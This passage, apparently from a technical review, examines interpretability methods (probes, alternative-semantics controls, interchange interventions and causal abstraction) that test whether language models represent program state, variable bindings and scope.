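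The adversarial drop remained after the blanking, at 9.1, 15.1 and 4.8 points. However, the adversarial semantics may simply be harder to compute. The two marker commands affect none of the three features under the original meanings, but all five commands affect at least one under the adversarial meanings, and four of them turn the robot. A probe with only a record would have more to work out and make more mistakes, so we should expect some drop even if the syntactic record hypothesis is true.

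One of the adversarial results suggests that the hidden states contain much of the record of the program text. For the program state two commands back, with the final grids visible, the two-layer probe scored 83.1 under the adversarial meanings and 85.4 under the original ones. Since the original state doesn't determine the adversarial state, the probe must have had access to more than the robot's original state, most likely the commands themselves. This is consistent with Jin and Rinard, who reject only the claim that the hidden states contain only that record.

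### Latent causal probing

Jin and Rinard themselves raised the objections about visible final grids and unequal difficulty later in 2024. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) says the drop in their first experiment could be due to the harder task rather than to anything the model had learned. It then works out what conditions a proper alternative semantics must meet.

The meanings of the commands can influence a probe's accuracy by three routes. They shape the text on which the model trains, the labels on which the probe trains, and the labels used to test the probe. Only the first route has to do with what the model learned. Write $M$ for the original meanings, $M'$ for the alternative ones, and $\text{acc}(A,B)$ for the accuracy when the model trains on text generated under $A$ and the probe trains and is tested on states computed under $B$. The contribution of the first route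 is

$$E=\text{acc}(M,M)-\text{acc}(M',M).$$

To measure $E$, an experimenter would have to train a second language model on text from a world in which the commands mean something else. This is prohibitively expensive for large models. The alternative-semantics control keeps the one model and changes the probe, so it measures a different quantity:

$$D=\text{acc}(M,M)-\text{acc}(M,M').$$

Jin and Rinard call $M'$ a valid baseline if it satisfies two conditions:

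$$\text{acc}(M',M')\ge\text{acc}(M,M),\qquad \text{acc}(M,M')\ge\text{acc}(M',M).$$

The first condition addresses the worry about the adversarial semantics by excluding alternatives that are harder than the original even for a model trained on them. The second guarantees that $D$ is never larger than $E$, because $D$ subtracts at least as much from the same number. So if the baseline is valid and $D$ is positive, $E$ is also positive, and at least some of the probe's accuracy comes from what the model learned.

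For their new experiment, Jin and Rinard left the marker commands alone and exchanged the other three, so that `turnRight` turns the robot left, `turnLeft` moves it forward and `move` turns it right. They argue that this baseline is valid by symmetry, since a model trained on the new text would be learning the same task with the names shuffled. This is clearly right for the first condition, but for the second the symmetry is exact only when two commands swap places, because undoing a three-way exchange produces a different exchange. This doesn't matter much, since they repeat the experiment in an appendix with just `move` and `turnLeft` swapped and get nearly identical results.

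They also removed the leak from the prompt. They replaced each final grid with a copy of the starting grid and had the model read random programs of 1 to 15 commands instead of writing its own. They separated the states after six to ten commands, which could have appeared as final grids in training, from those after fewer or more commands, which could not.

| States | Probe | Accuracy, original meanings | Drop under exchanged meanings |
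|---|---|---|---|
| After 6–10 commands | One hidden layer | about 48% | about 12 points |
| After 6–10 commands | Two hidden layers | about 51% | about 15 points |
| After 1–5 or 11–15 commands | One hidden layer | about 52% | about 4 points |
| After 1–5 or 11–15 commands | Two hidden layers | about 58% | about 7 points |

The probes were more accurate on the second group of states, but the drop was smaller, so raw accuracy is a poor guide to how much the model contributes. The drop was also positive when Jin and Rinard trained a probe on one group and tested it on the other. This is much better evidence against a pure record of the program text than the first experiment gave, because neither the final grids nor a harder set of meanings can explain it.

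When they exchanged only left and right, as in flip, the drop was only noise around zero. Jin and Rinard reply that the mirrored states are too similar to the originals, and that one positive result with a valid baseline is enough, while a negative result proves nothing. Their logic is sound because $D$ is only a lower bound on $E$. But their argument leaves little reason to rely on the small flip differences in the first paper.

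If the model has not learned a pure record of the program text, the natural alternative is that it has learned the robot's state. Jin's (2024) doctoral thesis, *On the Acquisition of Formal Semantics in Statistical Models of Language*, which combines the two methods, concludes that language models can infer the hidden variables behind their training text. But the hidden states could also contain something in between, such as the commands together with a running tally of right turns minus left turns. The tally would help a probe for the original direction and would be of little use once `move` and `turnLeft` had swapped meanings, so $D$ would be positive. The syntactic record hypothesis would be false in that the tally reflects what the commands mean, but the probe would still have to compute the robot's position. With accuracies around 50%, it is quite possible that the model computes part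 of the state and the probe computes the rest.

These experiments also do not show that the model uses what the probes find, which is Harding's second criterion. Jin and Rinard call their control a semantic probing intervention, but it changes the meanings of the commands, not the hidden states. Rinard told MIT News that it is an open question whether the model uses its internal picture of the robot's world to solve the task, and that "our experiments are not designed to answer this next question".

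### From robot commands to ordinary code

Jin acknowledges that the language was very simple and the model relatively small. For studying variables, the simplicity is the more serious limit. The model learned to track one robot through at most ten commands. These Karel programs contain no names, so the model did not have to resolve scope or bind variables to values. They also have no branches or loops, so commands always run in the order they appear in the text.

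In real programs, the next state can also depend on values that the code doesn't show. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) gives the example of code that branches on a random number or on the reply of an outside service. A model reading such code can't compute the next state and can at best track the probability of each possible state. In Karel, the grid and the command always determine the next state. A probe for uncertain states would need different labels, and an alternative semantics would have to change the probabilities as well as the outcomes.

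Researchers who probe larger systems don't always use a control of this kind. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) describes logistic-regression probes that predict program properties from the hidden states of coding agents, and it uses a second set of probes, trained on randomly permuted labels, as a check. Permuted labels have the same shortcoming as random ones, so a probe that computed the property from a record of the text would pass this check. The probes are linear, which is some reassurance because it limits how much they could compute.

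In an alternative-semantics control for scope, an experimenter could take nested functions like `f1` and `inner`, mix in programs without nesting, and label each use of `x` twice, once by Python's present rules and once by the rule of Python 2.0, which skipped enclosing functions. The experimenter would then train a separate probe on each set of labels, using the same program text and hidden states. The older rule involves fewer places to look for a name, so if its probe did worse, greater difficulty would be an unlikely explanation. Dynamic scope would be a poorer alternative because applying it requires working out which function called which. A low score might then reflect that difficulty, which is the same doubt the adversarial meanings raised.

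## Causal use and the binding of variables to values

Jin and Rinard did not test whether their model uses the information that the probes find. Other researchers have tested this for the values of variables by changing hidden states and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

### Ablation, steering and interchange

Harding's test for use relies on ablation, which removes information from a state. Steering and interchange interventions put something new into it.

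In steering, the researcher adds a fixed vector $v$ to the hidden states during a run, so that $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The vector is often the average difference between the states on two kinds of input. In 2024, Lucchetti and Guha edited programs without changing what they do, for example by renaming variables, until code models filled in the wrong type. Adding a steering vector often restored the right type, and vectors computed from Python also worked on TypeScript. The vector therefore influences how the model chooses a type. But if one vector corrects programs whose missing types differ, it can't represent any particular type, and it may just cancel the effect of the edits.

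In an interchange intervention, by contrast, the new content comes from running the model on another input, and a hypothesis about the model predicts one answer for each pair of inputs.

### One interchange on three assignments

Suppose a model reads this program and then has to give the value of `c`:

```python
a = 3
b = a
c = b
```

The source program is identical to the original except that its first line is `a = 8`. The researcher runs the model on the source program and records the hidden state at the `a` in `b = a`, in some middle layer. The researcher then runs the model on the original program, replacing the state at the same position and layer with the recorded one. The first line of the original program is still `a = 3`.

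The expected result of the swap depends on how the model finds the answer. If it carries values forward, the state at this position holds 3 as the value of `b`, so after the swap the later layers would pass on 8 as the answer. If the model instead traces the chain only once it reaches the question, going from `c` to `b`, from `b` to `a`, and from `a` to the number, the state only needs to record that `b` gets its value from `a`. This is true in both programs, so the answer would stay at 3.

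An answer of 8 could also come from a state that only records which number the program contains. Asking for the value of `a` instead of `c` tests this, since changing the value of `b` should not affect `a`.

| What the state at `a` in `b = a` holds | Answer for `c` after the swap | Answer for `a` after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The value of `b` | 8 | 3 |
| Only that `b` copies `a` | 3 | 3 |
| The number in the program | 8 | 8 |

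The result is hardest to interpret when both answers are 3, because the researcher may have picked a layer before the value reaches this position or after the model has passed it on.

Causal abstraction turns this procedure into a general test. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm $A$ with intermediate variables, here $v_b$ for the value of `b`, and proposes that a certain part $h$ of the network $N$ plays the role of $v_b$. For an original input $x$ and a source input $x'$, the two should agree after matching interventions:

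$$N\big(x;\ h \leftarrow h(x')\big) = A\big(x;\ v_b \leftarrow v_b(x')\big).$$

The share of input pairs for which this holds is the interchange intervention accuracy. The measure rests on the idea that a model implements an algorithm if interventions change the model's behaviour as they would change the algorithm's (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*). The choice of pairs matters. If `a` were 3 in both programs, every row of the table would predict the same answers, so even perfect agreement would not show which row was right.

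### How a small transformer learned to follow chains

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters on chains like this one. Each program has 17 lines, of which 16 are assignments and the last asks for the value of one variable. The variables are single letters and the values single digits. Here is a shorter example:

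```
a = 4
k = 7
b = a
m = k
c = b
n = m
#c:
```

The answer is 4, three steps from `c`. The chain through `k`, `m` and `n` is a distractor. Queried chains of one to four steps appeared equally often, and distractors could also branch off the queried chain. In early trials with simpler programs, models had learned shortcuts such as taking the value at the end of the longest chain. To prevent this, the generator extended long chains more often than short ones, so that most programs contained several long chains.

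Accuracy rose in two jumps. For the first 800 training steps, the model had learned only that the answer is a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56% and stayed there for thousands of steps. During this period the model mostly gave the number on the first line, or sometimes the one on the second, which is a good guess because long chains usually start near the top of the program. It was right over 90% of the time when the answer was on the first line. Accuracy climbed again after about step 34,000, and the final model got more than 99.9% of the unseen test programs right. Five more runs from different random starting points followed the same pattern.

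To see how the final model did this, Wu, Geiger and Millière made a source program for each test program by changing only the number at the root of the queried chain, the 4 in the example. They swapped in the source program's state at one position and layer at a time, and counted a success when the model's top answer became the new number. When the answer was not in the first two lines, successful swaps followed the chain from the right-hand side of one assignment to that of the next, and reached the queried variable in layer 10. This is consistent with the model carrying values forward.

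The researchers also swapped the outputs of single attention heads, the units that move information between positions. Each layer of this model has eight. Head 5 in layer 6 and head 7 in layer 7 mattered for the first step along the chain. Three heads in layers 7 to 9 handled the second and third steps, and three in layer 11 delivered the value to the output position. One head in layer 8 took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the model stores values in a similar format at each link of the chain.

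Some results fit this picture less well. In four-step programs, the trail disappears after the second assignment, although the model still answers correctly. The model was trained on chains of at most four steps, yet it stays accurate on chains of up to 13, as long as the answer is not in the first lines. It has only 12 layers, so moving a value by one assignment per layer would not reach the end of a 13-step chain. The model may sometimes skip links, or trace the last ones backwards from the query. Either way, the heads that Wu, Geiger and Millière identified are only part of the mechanism.

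The final model also still uses the early first-line guess, although the second-line guess faded. When the answer to a program of two or more steps is on the first line, the model copies it to the output position after layer 1 and shows no sign of following the chain. Swaps there succeeded more than 80% of the time throughout the rest of training. The general mechanism overrides this guess when the answer is on another line.

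On programs of the usual length, the two mechanisms give the same correct answers, so accuracy doesn't show that there are two. The difference appeared on programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines, where accuracy fell sharply if the answer was on the first line and stayed high otherwise. A large share of the model's correct answers are therefore weak evidence that it had bound the variables to their values. Yetman's condition of robustness lets us accept the general mechanism and reject the shortcut, even though both are in the same network.

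### Where the bindings are

Wu, Geiger and Millière also tried swapping only small parts of the states on the right-hand sides of assignments. They compressed each state to 256 numbers and trained two sparse linear classifiers on them. One predicted the digit in the line using 10 of the numbers, and the other predicted the variable on the left using 26. The state at the `4` in `a = 4` therefore also records that `a` is the variable receiving it. Swapping only the 10 numbers used for the digit had the intended effect in 92.17% of cases, and swapping only the 26 used for the variable name had it in 87.08%. A state that holds both a name and a value, each replaceable without the other, is close to what value binding means.

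However, linear probes failed to recover the complete program state. They were used at the end of each line to predict what all 26 letters stood for. At the best layer, they predicted the right value for 30.87% of the variables that had one and got the whole state right only 8.90% of the time. Wu, Geiger and Millière take this as a sign that the model tracks only the bindings needed for the answer.

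That explanation can't be right as it stands, because the query comes last and no state in the first 16 lines can depend on which variable it will name. If values move forward along the queried chain, they must also move along the distractor chains, except where the model can predict which chain the query will concern. A better explanation is that each binding stays at the line that created it and the model never collects them in one vector. Jin and Rinard probed for a whole program state in one place and partly found it. The failure here shows that a model can have usable information about every variable without such a summary.

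The programs contain no functions or nested blocks, and every `b` in a program is the same variable, so matching names by spelling is enough to find the right assignment. The experiment therefore tests value binding but not scope resolution.

### Binding in pretrained models

Feng and Steinhardt (2024) had already looked for binding in general language models of the Pythia and LLaMA families. According to Wu, Geiger and Millière, they found that every sufficiently large model attaches the same "binding ID" vector to an entity and its attribute, then retrieves the attribute by matching the vectors. In code, the states for `x` and `5` in `x = 5` would share one vector, and the states for `y` and `7` in `y = 7` would share another. Swapping the vectors at `5` and `7` should then make the model answer that `x` is 7. Feng and Steinhardt could also transplant the vectors from one task to another,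 which suggests that the mechanism is general.

Later researchers mostly thought of the shared label as a position in a list. On this view, a model finds the value of `x` by working out that `x` belongs to, say, the second pair. In *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger argue that this holds only for short lists. They tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, but used all ten of their tasks on only two of them. Most of the tasks concern people and things, as in "Ann loves pie", but one uses Python dictionaries.

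Their interchange can be applied directly to assignments. Suppose the original program is `a = 1`, `j = 2`, `p = 3`, `t = 4` and the question is what `t` holds. The source program is `j = 1`, `a = 3`, `p = 2`, `t = 4`, and its question is what `a` holds. The researcher copies the state at the last token of the source question, just before the model retrieves the answer, into the run on the original program. Each hypothesis about the content of this state predicts a different answer.

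| What the copied state contains | Answer in the original program |
|---|---|
| A position ("the second assignment") | 2 |
| A name ("whatever `a` holds") | 1 |
| A pointer to the answer itself ("the `3`") | 3 |
| Nothing that matters | 4 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found all three kinds of content. In lists of 20 groups, position determined the answer near the beginning and the end. In the middle, it explained only about 20% of the answers, and many of the others were a group or two away from the position in the copied state. The models relied more on the name or the pointer there, and word order determined which one they used. In `x = 5`, the state at `5` can include the name `x`, because `x` comes first, so a model asked for the value of `x` can look for the name. A model asked which variable holds 5 needs the pointer, because the state at `x` can't contain the 5 that follows it.

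The pointer prediction, 3, is also the correct answer to the source question, so the swap might have just copied a finished answer. To check this, the researchers used source answers that didn't occur in the original text. The models then relied on position instead of giving the source answer. When the researchers made the swap one layer later, the models did give the source answer. So the earlier state contained something that the model still had to look up.

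Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula with fitted weights. For one model and task, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual answer probabilities after swaps, where 1 would be identical. Position alone scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely. The formula has only a few dozen weights and the comparison covered thousands of combinations, so overfitting probably doesn't explain the high score. But the formula describes how the mechanisms trade off on average, including the near misses, and is not an algorithm that gets bindings right.

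An assignment's position in a list depends on how the program is written. Reordering the four assignments above would change all their positions but none of the values. The positional mechanism may still have semantic content, because a model can use a position as an address, and addresses are always arbitrary. The test is whether the address leads to the value that the variable holds. In these tasks every item occurs only once, so no variable is reassigned. Adding a second assignment, `a = 6`, would show whether the model looks up the current value or just any value that once appeared next to the name.

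### Readable by a probe, readable by the model

An interchange can also show whether the rest of a network can decode the state that a probe reads. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, compared interchanges with probes on short Python programs whose answers are single digits. They tested 16 models from 2023 to 2025 and did most of the detailed work on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

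At every layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the answer from the state at the end of the prompt. They then copied the same state into a second run, where the model saw the question but not the code, and ran the remaining layers. After subtracting the model's preference for certain digits when it sees the question alone, they checked whether the right answer scored highest.

In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe first succeeded an average of 10.7 layers, or about 38% of the model's depth, before both methods were right at the same layer. Chen and colleagues call this interval "brewing". The average exaggerates the contrast a little, because both methods can't be right before the probe is. A fairer figure is that the probe was right no later than the model's own layers in 74.2% of programs. The result also held when the researchers required two or three correct layers in a row, so lucky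 guesses by the probe don't explain it.

The gap varied with the kind of program. With one level of function calls, 61.1% of programs reached the point where both methods succeeded and kept the right answer to the end. With three nested levels, only 2.5% did. The probe found the answer at about the same depth in both cases, so probing alone would have missed most of the difference.

Loops and their written-out equivalents also diverged after the probe first succeeded. In programs that repeat an update such as `a, b = b, a + 1`, the loop version had the advantage in the late layers. Chen and colleagues copied the outputs of two late perceptrons from each loop run into the matching written-out run. This closed 82.6% of the gap in the score for the correct answer, compared with 29.5% when they copied an output from an unrelated program, but it corrected only 13 of 70 wrong answers.

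They also tried to correct failures in programs where the probe found the right answer but the model's own layers never did, and where no wrong digit dominated either. Reinserting the state from the probe's first success near the end of the model produced the correct answer in 22% to 38% of these cases. A disturbance that merely replaced each wrong digit with another at random would have corrected about 11%, so some of these states probably did contain a usable answer.

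A failure in the run without code is harder to interpret, because a state might be useful only together with the program, which later layers can still read in the normal run. The pointers that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found are of this kind, since they are useless once the text they point to is removed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on this way of reading the state. It shows when a state is sufficient without the program, which may be well after the model starts to use that state. Their programs also never use the same name for different things, so a model could again rely on spelling to tell which variable a name refers to.

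### Swaps that wake up an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that swapping part of a state can change the output in the expected way even though the model doesn't normally use that part. Swapping the whole state doesn't raise this problem.

To swap along one direction $v$ of length 1, the researcher measures how far each state extends along it, $p = v\cdot h$, and corrects the original state by the difference:

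$$h' = h_{\text{orig}} + (p_{\text{source}} - p_{\text{orig}})\,v.$$

Suppose a state consists of two numbers. The first is 0 when `x` is 3 and 1 when `x` is 8, but no later layer uses it. A high second number would make the model answer 8, but it is 0 on every normal input. The original state, with `x` equal to 3, is $(0,0)$, and the source state, with `x` equal to 8, is $(1,0)$. Swapping the whole state has no effect on the answer. But swapping only the component along the diagonal $v=(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives $(0.5,\,0.5)$. The second number is now 0.5 instead of 0, so the model may answer 8. Someone who saw only this result would conclude that the diagonal holds the value of `x`.

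Makelov and colleagues reported such a case in GPT-2, on a task where one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. They found a direction inside a perceptron that appeared to carry the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this perceptron hardly contributes to the task. They consider swaps in the residual stream less prone to this problem, and found a direction there that did carry the order.

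Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion" and see these cases as simply facts about how networks spread information over directions. Their best argument concerns the test for an illusion, which repeats the swap using only the part of the direction that later weights act on and checks whether the effect survives. They apply it to Makelov and colleagues' own toy network, which copies its input through a single unit. Replacing that unit's value in a run on input 1 with its value from a run on input 5 gives an output of 5, as it should. The restricted swap gives only 1.8, so a direction that both sides consider genuine fails the test. Wu and colleagues add that in the disputed perceptrons the swap produced the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they would count as finding nothing.

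The reply shows that the test is unreliable and the GPT-2 example weak. It doesn't rule out the possibility that the two-number example illustrates, and both sides seem to accept the algebra behind that example. (Geiger later co-authored the conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper.) A dormant route shows what the network could do. But a claim that the network represents the value of `x` is about what it uses in ordinary runs, so a dormant route is a false positive for that claim.

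This worry applies less to the subspace results on assignment chains. Wu, Geiger and Millière worked in the residual stream and chose components by how well they predicted the digit or the name, without training them to change the output. Swapping whole states at similar positions also worked, unlike in the two-number example.

### When the map is too flexible

In many experiments, the researchers don't know which part of a hidden state to swap, so they train a reversible map $\phi$ to find it. The map turns the hidden state into another list of numbers. The researchers swap some of these numbers between runs and convert the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. Training adjusts $\phi$ until the swaps have the effects that the algorithm implies. Usually, $\phi$ is linear and amounts to a rotation.

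The definition of causal abstraction does not require a linear map. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, for any network and any algorithm for the task, some map aligns the two perfectly, so the test is uninformative without a restriction such as linearity.

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. No two inputs produce the same state at any layer.
3. At each layer, some state leads to each possible output.
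4. The network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network gives the right answers on the task.

Roughly, the second assumption lets a flexible map identify every input from its state and label it however the algorithm requires. The third guarantees that the map can then send each swapped state to one that produces the required answer. The map therefore computes the algorithm, and the network only has to give each input a distinct state. This extends Pimentel and colleagues' argument about unlimited probes to interventions, and Pimentel co-wrote both papers.

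Sutter and colleagues found this problem in experiments with Pythia models on a version of the recipient task. They used an algorithm whose one variable records the order in which the names appear. With a nonlinear map, interchange accuracy reached 100% on networks with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. But a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it too may have learned part of the task.

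Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores in another form, but if they allow nonlinear maps, a perfect score may mean nothing. Sutter and colleagues offer no general solution and recommend deciding case by case. As with probes, the choice of map is a hypothesis about how the network stores information, and interchange accuracy means little without that hypothesis.

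One of their results suggests a partial solution. The nonlinear map failed when the test sentences used names that had not occurred in training. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists for a given set of inputs, but not that a map learned from some of those inputs will work on the rest. For chains of assignments, a researcher could train the map on programs with the letters `a` to `m` and test it on `n` to `z`, or train on two-step chains and test on four-step ones. Running the same procedure on a random network would show how much the map can achieve by itself.

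The root-value swaps avoid the dilemma because they replace whole states and need no map. A whole state contains much besides the value, but the two programs differ only in one digit, so the swap can transfer only differences which that digit causes. This design is harder to apply to scope because changing which declaration a name refers to usually means adding an assignment, moving a line or changing the indentation. A whole-state swap would transfer the effects of that edit along with the new reference.

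## Variable scope as a test case

Researchers have studied how networks bind variables to values much more closely than how they resolve scope. The work on scope consists of a few probing studies and a proof that a transformer could resolve names. None of it shows that a trained model represents which declaration a name refers to.

### What a transformer could compute

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Are Efficient Compilers, Provably*, prove that a transformer can link names to their declarations as a compiler does. They invented a small language called Mini-Husky, in which curly braces mark nested blocks and an inner variable can shadow an outer one. One of their examples, slightly shortened, has four variables called `a`:

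```
let a = 1;
let x = a;
let a = 2;
{
    let a = 3;
    { let a = 4; }
    let y = a;
}
let z = a;
```

Here `x` is 1, `y` is 3 and `z` is 2. Someone who always took the nearest earlier declaration of `a` would get 4 for both `y` and `z`.

In symbol resolution, the network must output, for each name, either what it refers to or an error if it refers to nothing. Let $L$ be the number of tokens in the program and $D$ a limit on the depth of its syntax tree. The theorem states that some transformer with a fixed number of attention heads per layer resolves every name correctly in all such programs, and that its number of layers and the length of its vectors are both $O(\log L + D)$. Doubling the length of the program therefore adds only a constant amount to each. The network in the proof works in three stages:

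1. It builds the syntax tree from the bottom up, in at most $D$ rounds.
2. It goes back down the tree and labels every declaration and every name with a short list of the blocks around it.
3. One more layer of attention uses these labels to match each name with its declaration.

Zhai and colleagues wrote this network rather than training it. They used Cybertron, a special-purpose language whose basic operations they had shown a transformer can carry out. One of these operations finds, for each token, the nearest relevant item to its left. In a program whose variables are all called `x`, that operation alone is enough to implement the rule "take the nearest earlier assignment". The same architecture can therefore implement this wrong rule as well as the right one, and the wrong one needs fewer operations. Which rule a trained network learns depends on its data and training, which the theorem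 does not cover.

The constructed network also reads the program in both directions, unlike most current code models. The paper includes trained models, but its main experiments test type checking, not symbol resolution. The theorem is still useful against the claim that a transformer of reasonable size couldn't resolve scope at all.

### Two early probing tasks

*Probing Pretrained Models of Source Code* (2022) describes a task called "Is Variable Declared". The researchers take a declaration in a Java program, such as `float x = 0`, and at a random place further down they insert a line that prints `x`. A probe then predicts from the hidden states of the inserted name whether `x` is declared at that point. If the new line falls outside the block that declares `x`, the answer is no.

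The task tests scope, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't show which declaration a name refers to. Distance is also a clue, since a line inserted further down is more likely to be outside the block. The baseline always predicts "declared", so it can't measure how much distance alone helps. Gorgone and Carcassi summarize earlier probing as showing that code models capture namespaces more readily than complex semantic properties. If that evidence comes from tasks like this one, some of the apparent ease may be due to distance.

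A year later, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Implant Global and Local Hierarchy Information to Sequence based Code Representation Models*, introduced "Variable Scope Detection", in which a model has to decide whether two variables in a program are in the same scope. They had trained their networks to recognise which programming-contest problem a program solves, and took the hidden states $h_A$ and $h_B$ of the two variables from these networks. For scope itself they trained only a small scorer with one weight matrix $W_s$:

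$$p_{\text{same scope}} = \operatorname{sigmoid}(h_A W_s h_B).$$

Half of the pairs were in the same scope, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Network | Python (%) | C++ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HiT (their own) | 80.27 | 76.12 |
| GGNN, a graph network | 79.81 | 68.94 |
| GREAT, a transformer with added program structure | 79.39 | 69.38 |
| Plain transformer | 77.18 | 63.77 |

HiT receives the path from the root of the syntax tree to each token as an additional input. Its lead therefore shows that the hidden states retain block structure when the researchers supply it, not that a network infers it from the text. The plain transformer did not receive these paths, but its low score on C++ is hard to interpret because it had also learned the contest task poorly (67.87% against HiT's 93.27%).

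The labels are a bigger problem. In one of the paper's C++ examples, an `if` branch contains `C = B` and the `else` branch contains `A = D`. Zhang and colleagues count `C` and `B` as in the same scope, and `C` and `A` as in different scopes. But neither branch declares a variable, so all four declarations must be outside the `if` statement, and each variable's scope includes both branches. In this example, the label records which branch an occurrence is in, and a network could represent that fact about the syntax tree without linking any name to a declaration.

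### Heads that move type information

*Beyond Syntax* (North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo, 2025) announces a study of "variable declaration and function scope" in three general language models: Pythia 2.8B, GPT-J 6B and Llama 2 7B. Its experiments cover only variable types, and it lists function scope under future work. As of October 2026, the researchers do not appear to have published a follow-up on function scope.

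The experiments bear on scope indirectly, because finding a variable's declared type involves finding its declaration. North and colleagues generated programs in Python, Java and Go and looked for attention heads that, at a variable's name, attend most strongly to the token for its type. They kept only heads that did this in every example in all three languages, and found some in each model. Python and Go normally put the type after the name, and these models can attend only to earlier tokens, so the heads presumably find the type when the name occurs again.

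They then trained probes with one hidden layer to predict a variable's type from the residual stream at its name. The probes were always right on the language they were trained on, and between 72% and 100% accurate on the other two. North and colleagues conclude that the models represent types independently of language. However, a word such as `int` is a type in all three languages, so an attention head that merely copied the type token to the variable's name would also let a probe transfer. They report no control for this.

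In the ablation, they set the output of all these heads to zero and ran the same probes again. These are the accuracies on each probe's own language:

| Model | Python | Java | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.00 → 0.55 | 1.00 → 0.85 | 1.00 → 0.40 |
| GPT-J 6B | 1.00 → 0.30 | 1.00 → 0.95 | 1.00 → 0.85 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.00 → 0.44 | 1.00 → 0.98 | 1.00 → 0.91 |

On the other languages, accuracy fell to between 0.20 and 0.75. North and colleagues suggest that the Java and Go probes could fall back on features specific to their language, though the Go probe on Llama 2 doesn't fit this explanation. They also raise the possibility that the models internally translate all code into something like Python, but say this needs more investigation.

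The ablation shows that the probes rely on something the heads supply, but not that the model relies on it too, because North and colleagues measured the probes' accuracy and not the model's output. Zeroing several heads also produces hidden states unlike any in the probes' training data, so a probe may fail even if the type is still encoded in a slightly different form. Retraining the probes on the altered model or zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heads would test this, but the paper reports neither.

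In the samples the paper shows, the three variables are called `x`, `y` and `z`, so a head can find the right type by matching names. A test of scope would need two variables called `x`, say an `int` in one function and a string in another. If the head still attended to the right type at each use, it would be doing more than matching names.

### Clusters that follow the spelling

In the more recent *Syntax vs. Semantics*, Zhao and Du (2026) generated 1,000 random programs with variables named `a` to `z` and recorded the layer-20 hidden state of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model at each variable reference. They trained a sparse probe to predict the variable's letter, kept the 30 dimensions most important to its predictions, and projected these onto a plane. The points formed a separate cluster for each letter. They take this clustering as evidence that the model has learned abstract variables,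 independent of surface syntax.

The spelling of the token alone would produce these clusters. Every `v` enters the network as the same vector, so before the first layer the 26 letters already form 26 perfect clusters. The residual stream carries that vector forward, and selecting the dimensions that best predict the letter picks out whatever remains of it. A network with random weights would be a useful comparison and might well produce the same clusters.

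The `v` in one random program and the `v` in another are different variables with the same name. A map of variables would have to separate them, or at least separate two variables called `v` within one program, but the published clusters group them all together.

Zhao and Du have better evidence from an ablation. They found the eight attention heads that attend most from a variable's uses to its definitions, switched them off, and had the model fill in a missing variable name in real code. For comparison, they switched off eight random heads.

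| Model and language | All heads on | Eight binding heads off | Eight random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Python | 0.335 | 0.265 | 0.295 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JavaScript | 0.304 | 0.271 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Python | 0.890 | 0.853 | 0.882 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, JavaScript | 0.861 | 0.821 | 0.862 |

Because the scores come from the model's own output, this is evidence that the model uses these heads. The effect is modest, about 3 to 4 points more than for random heads. The task also doesn't require scope resolution, because the model only has to produce the variable's name. In the `f`, `g` and `h` program, a model that fills in `x` after `return` is right even if it has linked the name to the wrong `x`.

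Their theory also describes something less than scope resolution. It predicts that a head which resolves references will score pairs of tokens with a matrix of nearly rank 1, and they report a head in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with an effective rank of about 1.19. Leaving token positions aside, a head of exactly rank 1 gives a use at position $i$ and an earlier token at position $j$ the score

$$s_{ij} = (h_i\cdot\mu_{\text{use}})\,(\mu_{\text{src}}\cdot h_j).$$

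For a given use, the first factor is the same for every candidate $j$, so the candidates rank in the same order for all uses where that factor is positive. Such a head could distinguish definitions from other tokens, but it couldn't match `x` to one definition and `y` to another. Any matching of names would have to come from the smaller components of the matrix or from other heads.

Zhao and Du also fine-tuned the models to strengthen these heads, which raised the scores by about 2 to 4 points. To label the training code, they treated the first occurrence of each name as its definition and all later ones as uses. This is the "first assignment in the text" rule, which fails on the second version of our program, so the improvement isn't evidence that the models got better at resolving scope.

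In 2024, Anand and colleagues found gaps in the attention of older code models. The models' attention covered about half of the data-flow relations and 30% to 40% of the syntactic ones, and it mostly missed links between syntactic tokens and identifiers. Scope in Python sometimes depends on such a link, as between `global` and `x` in `global x`.

### Programs for an adequate test

The design below is an illustration, not a reported experiment. It begins with the two versions of the `f`, `g` and `h` program, in both of which `g`'s `x` is the module's. The test also needs programs in which `g`'s `x` is `f`'s. Moving `g` inside `f` achieves this but changes the indentation too. Python offers a smaller edit:

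```python
x = 1

def f():
    x = 2
    def h():
        x = 3
        return x
    def g():
        global x
        return x
    return g()

print(f())
```

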